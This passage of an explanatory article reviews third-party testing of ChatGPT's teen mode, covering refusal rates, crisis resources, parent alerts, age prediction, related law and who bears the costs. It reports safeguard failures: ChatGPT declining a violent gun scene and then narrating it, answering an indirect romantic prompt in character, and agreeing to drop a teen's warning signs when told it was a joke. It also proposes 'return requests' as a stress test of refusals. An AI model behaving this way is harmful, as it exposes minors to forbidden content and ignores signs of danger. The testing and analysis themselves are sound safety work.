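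### How the promises held up

The Institute, part of Common Sense Media, had already been testing ChatGPT on teenage accounts when OpenAI announced the mode. It ran its prompts between 13 July and 17 August, then repeated them between 25 August and 28 September on accounts that had the new mode. The two rounds came to more than 4,000 prompts.

ChatGPT refused every romantic or sexual role-play prompt in both rounds. That is a good result, but the new mode can't take the credit for it, since the refusals were just as complete before the launch. Nor does a perfect record prove a failure rate of zero. If a model failed independently with probability p on each of 100 prompts, it would have a 5 per cent chance of refusing them all when

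(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05,

which gives p ≈ 0.03. A clean result on 100 prompts is thus compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3 per cent.

Less obvious forms of role-play got through. ChatGPT turned down messages such as a wish to kiss it, but when a tester asked whether it was cheating on her, it answered as a partner would. It also played violent scenes that the written rule forbids. In one, about a shooting at a carnival, ChatGPT promised to keep the violence non-graphic, then narrated as the father of a frightened girl. Testers had been able to do the same before the launch.

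Many protections outside role-play did worse. Child and adolescent psychiatrists had identified 201 prompts that called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a named professional. ChatGPT included such a resource in 77 per cent of its replies before the launch and 74 per cent after it, and the share that named a hotline fell from 33 to 23 per cent. It more often encouraged teenagers to involve a trusted adult, in 94 per cent of replies compared with 87 before. More than a dozen new accounts were linked to a parent, and none triggered an alert to that parent, even after up to an hour of explicit talk about suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. The Institute rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18.

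OpenAI told NPR that it had serious concerns about the method, especially for the alerts. A link between a parent's account and a teenager's takes about three hours to become active, and the company said the testers hadn't waited long enough. The Institute found that this was true of some accounts, but others had been linked for longer and still produced no alert. OpenAI added the waiting time to its help pages only after reviewing the assessment, so the testers probably couldn't have planned for it. The objection weakens the finding on alerts, which now rests on fewer accounts, but doesn't affect the role-play results.

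The Institute acknowledges other weaknesses in the before-and-after comparison. OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds, so the differences may not come from the teen mode. The Institute also didn't calculate how often its raters agreed, and it didn't test voice conversations, which featured prominently in the newspaper's investigation of Meta.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) discloses that the Institute receives money from philanthropy and from industry, including makers of products it evaluates. Business Today names the OpenAI Foundation among the funders. This funding could make the Institute lenient towards OpenAI, but its verdict shows little sign of that. The Institute could also be biased against OpenAI, since Common Sense Media campaigns for online safety. The Institute says that funders have no influence over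 what it publishes.

### Did the testers ask to go back?

The assessment reports no test in which ChatGPT refused a role-play and the tester then asked it to return to the earlier scene. ChatGPT's perfect record on sexual role-play therefore shows how reliably it refuses such prompts, but not whether it keeps refusing when asked to return to an earlier scene.

Two other results suggest that this would be worth testing. When a tester asked ChatGPT to play a scene in which a woman threatens herself with a gun, it wrote that it wouldn't, then began to narrate the scene in the next sentence. Bosco and Srinivasan had seen something similar in much smaller models, which opened their replies with a disclaimer and then complied. The Institute recommends that ChatGPT write no more of a violent or sexual scene after declining to continue it. A return request tests whether ChatGPT meets that standard.

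In the second case, a tester posing as a 13-year-old described going without sleep for three days and hearing voices, then told ChatGPT to forget it because it had been a joke. ChatGPT replied that it had removed the disclosures from its memory, though it still recommended talking to an adult. A casual request can lead a chatbot to set aside something that should make it more careful, whether that is a warning sign, as here, or its own refusal, as when a user asks to return to an earlier scene.

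### Teenagers on adult accounts

None of these restrictions applies to a teenager whom the company mistakes for an adult. OpenAI tries to identify these teenagers with a model that predicts age from signals such as the topics users discuss and the times of day they are active. The Institute tested the model with several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days, testers sent roughly 1,000 prompts about middle-school homework, locker combinations and the start of puberty, and eventually wrote that they were 13.

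None of the accounts switched to the teen mode. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026), written for the Institute, quotes a reply in which ChatGPT reassured the user about how people develop "at 13". The model had evidently used the stated age, but the account remained an adult account.

In its announcement, OpenAI had promised the teen mode to anyone who states an age between 13 and 17. This may mean only the age entered for the account. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* says the mode is triggered by age information from the account, a verified age or the prediction system, and that OpenAI admits its automated systems make mistakes. A parent reading the announcement would probably not expect telling the chatbot one's age to have a different effect from telling the company.

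Meta had the same problem in April 2025, when users who merely said they were underage could often get romantic role-play from Meta AI. The consequences may be milder at OpenAI, because ChatGPT might have refused sexual role-play with a self-described 13-year-old anyway. The Institute doesn't report whether its testers tried it on the adult accounts.

A company could treat any stated age under 18 as a reason to switch the account at once. This would catch the testers, but also an adult who writes a story with a 13-year-old narrator. Every method of guessing age involves a similar choice. Suppose a service has 900,000 adult users and 50,000 minors who registered as adults. These invented detectors show what happens as the company makes detection stricter:

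| Detector | Minors found | Minors missed | Adults wrongly restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds 50% of the minors, flags 0.5% of adults | 25,000 | 25,000 | 4,500 |
| Finds 80%, flags 2% | 40,000 | 10,000 | 18,000 |
| Finds 95%, flags 10% | 47,500 | 2,500 | 90,000 |

About two in three of the people the strictest detector restricts are adults. The most lenient detector leaves half of the minors with the adult version, where only the model's refusals and the company's filters can block a forbidden scene. A successful return request could still give those minors such a scene.

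Companies have released little data on how well their own detectors perform. In *Expanding Teen Account Protections to Teens Around the World* (2026), Meta says it is extending its detection of suspected teenagers on Instagram to every country and calls the results encouraging, but it gives no error rates. The Institute likewise found no published data from OpenAI that would let outsiders check each feature of the teen mode.

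### What the law adds

The New Mexico order restricts what Meta's chatbots can do with children, while a much larger settlement focuses on identifying underage users. On 26 August 2026, Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion over ten years to settle claims by 52 attorneys general of US states and territories. According to Mondaq's *Meta's $18 Billion Settlement* (2026), Meta must also introduce tools that can identify underage users who enter a false birth date, and an independent auditor will monitor its compliance.

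The settlement arose from claims about social media, and most of the duties Mondaq lists for teenage accounts, such as a two-hour daily limit and a night-time curfew, have little to do with role-play. Better age detection could still help, because Meta uses it to decide who may talk to AI characters.

California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, imposes specific duties towards users whom the operator knows to be minors, so much depends on what counts as knowing. When a user tells ChatGPT they are 13 and it discusses being 13 with them, OpenAI's model has received the information, but the account is unaffected. If the law counted that as knowledge, companies would have a strong reason to apply ages given in chat to the user's account. Otherwise, they could comply without doing so.

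Meta complains that many countries' laws require it to treat teenagers differently but don't specify how to establish their age, and that others demand invasive checks on everyone. It wants app stores to verify age once and pass the result to every app, and in Australia it has begun to use an age range supplied by Apple. One check per phone would spare users from giving identity documents to dozens of companies. It would also shift much of the work from Meta to Apple and Google, and presumably some of the blame.

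### Who bears the cost

Teenagers who used role-play harmlessly lose the most. In *Meta Empowers Parents to Supervise Teen Interactions with AI Characters*, the head of ConnectSafely, an internet safety organisation, argues that most young people have positive interactions with chatbots, so one rule doesn't suit them all. Meta is promoting one of his articles to parents on Instagram, so he is not neutral about its policies. But even the Youth AI Safety Institute, which considers Character.AI dangerous for minors, mentions at least two studies in which companion chatbots showed promise in reducing loneliness, though it warns against treating this as settled.

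How much teenagers lose depends on what the company removes. A ban on sexual role-play does not need to stop a 15-year-old from rehearsing a difficult conversation or playing a detective in a country house. Character.AI's ban removes these uses along with the romances, and Stories only partly replaces them. OpenAI's written rule would still allow most of these uses. But a narrow rule requires the model to detect when a permitted story becomes a forbidden one, which a complete ban makes unnecessary.

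If OpenAI wrongly places an adult in the teen mode, they can leave it by proving their age to an outside identity service. This means handing over personal information to get back what they had before, and some will prefer to put up with the restrictions.

Removing role-play for some users also does not protect adults. Meta kept romantic role-play for them, at first even with personas of high-school age. After the newspaper's enquiries, some user-made personas that had presented themselves as children began to call themselves "ageless", though they sometimes failed to keep this up as a conversation went on. An adult could presumably still have asked such a persona to return to its earlier role.

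A ban by one company doesn't bind the others. Common Sense Media (2026) found in January that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, offered AI companions but did a poor job of identifying users under 18. Some of the 2 million young people who lost their chats on Character.AI may have started new ones on Grok.
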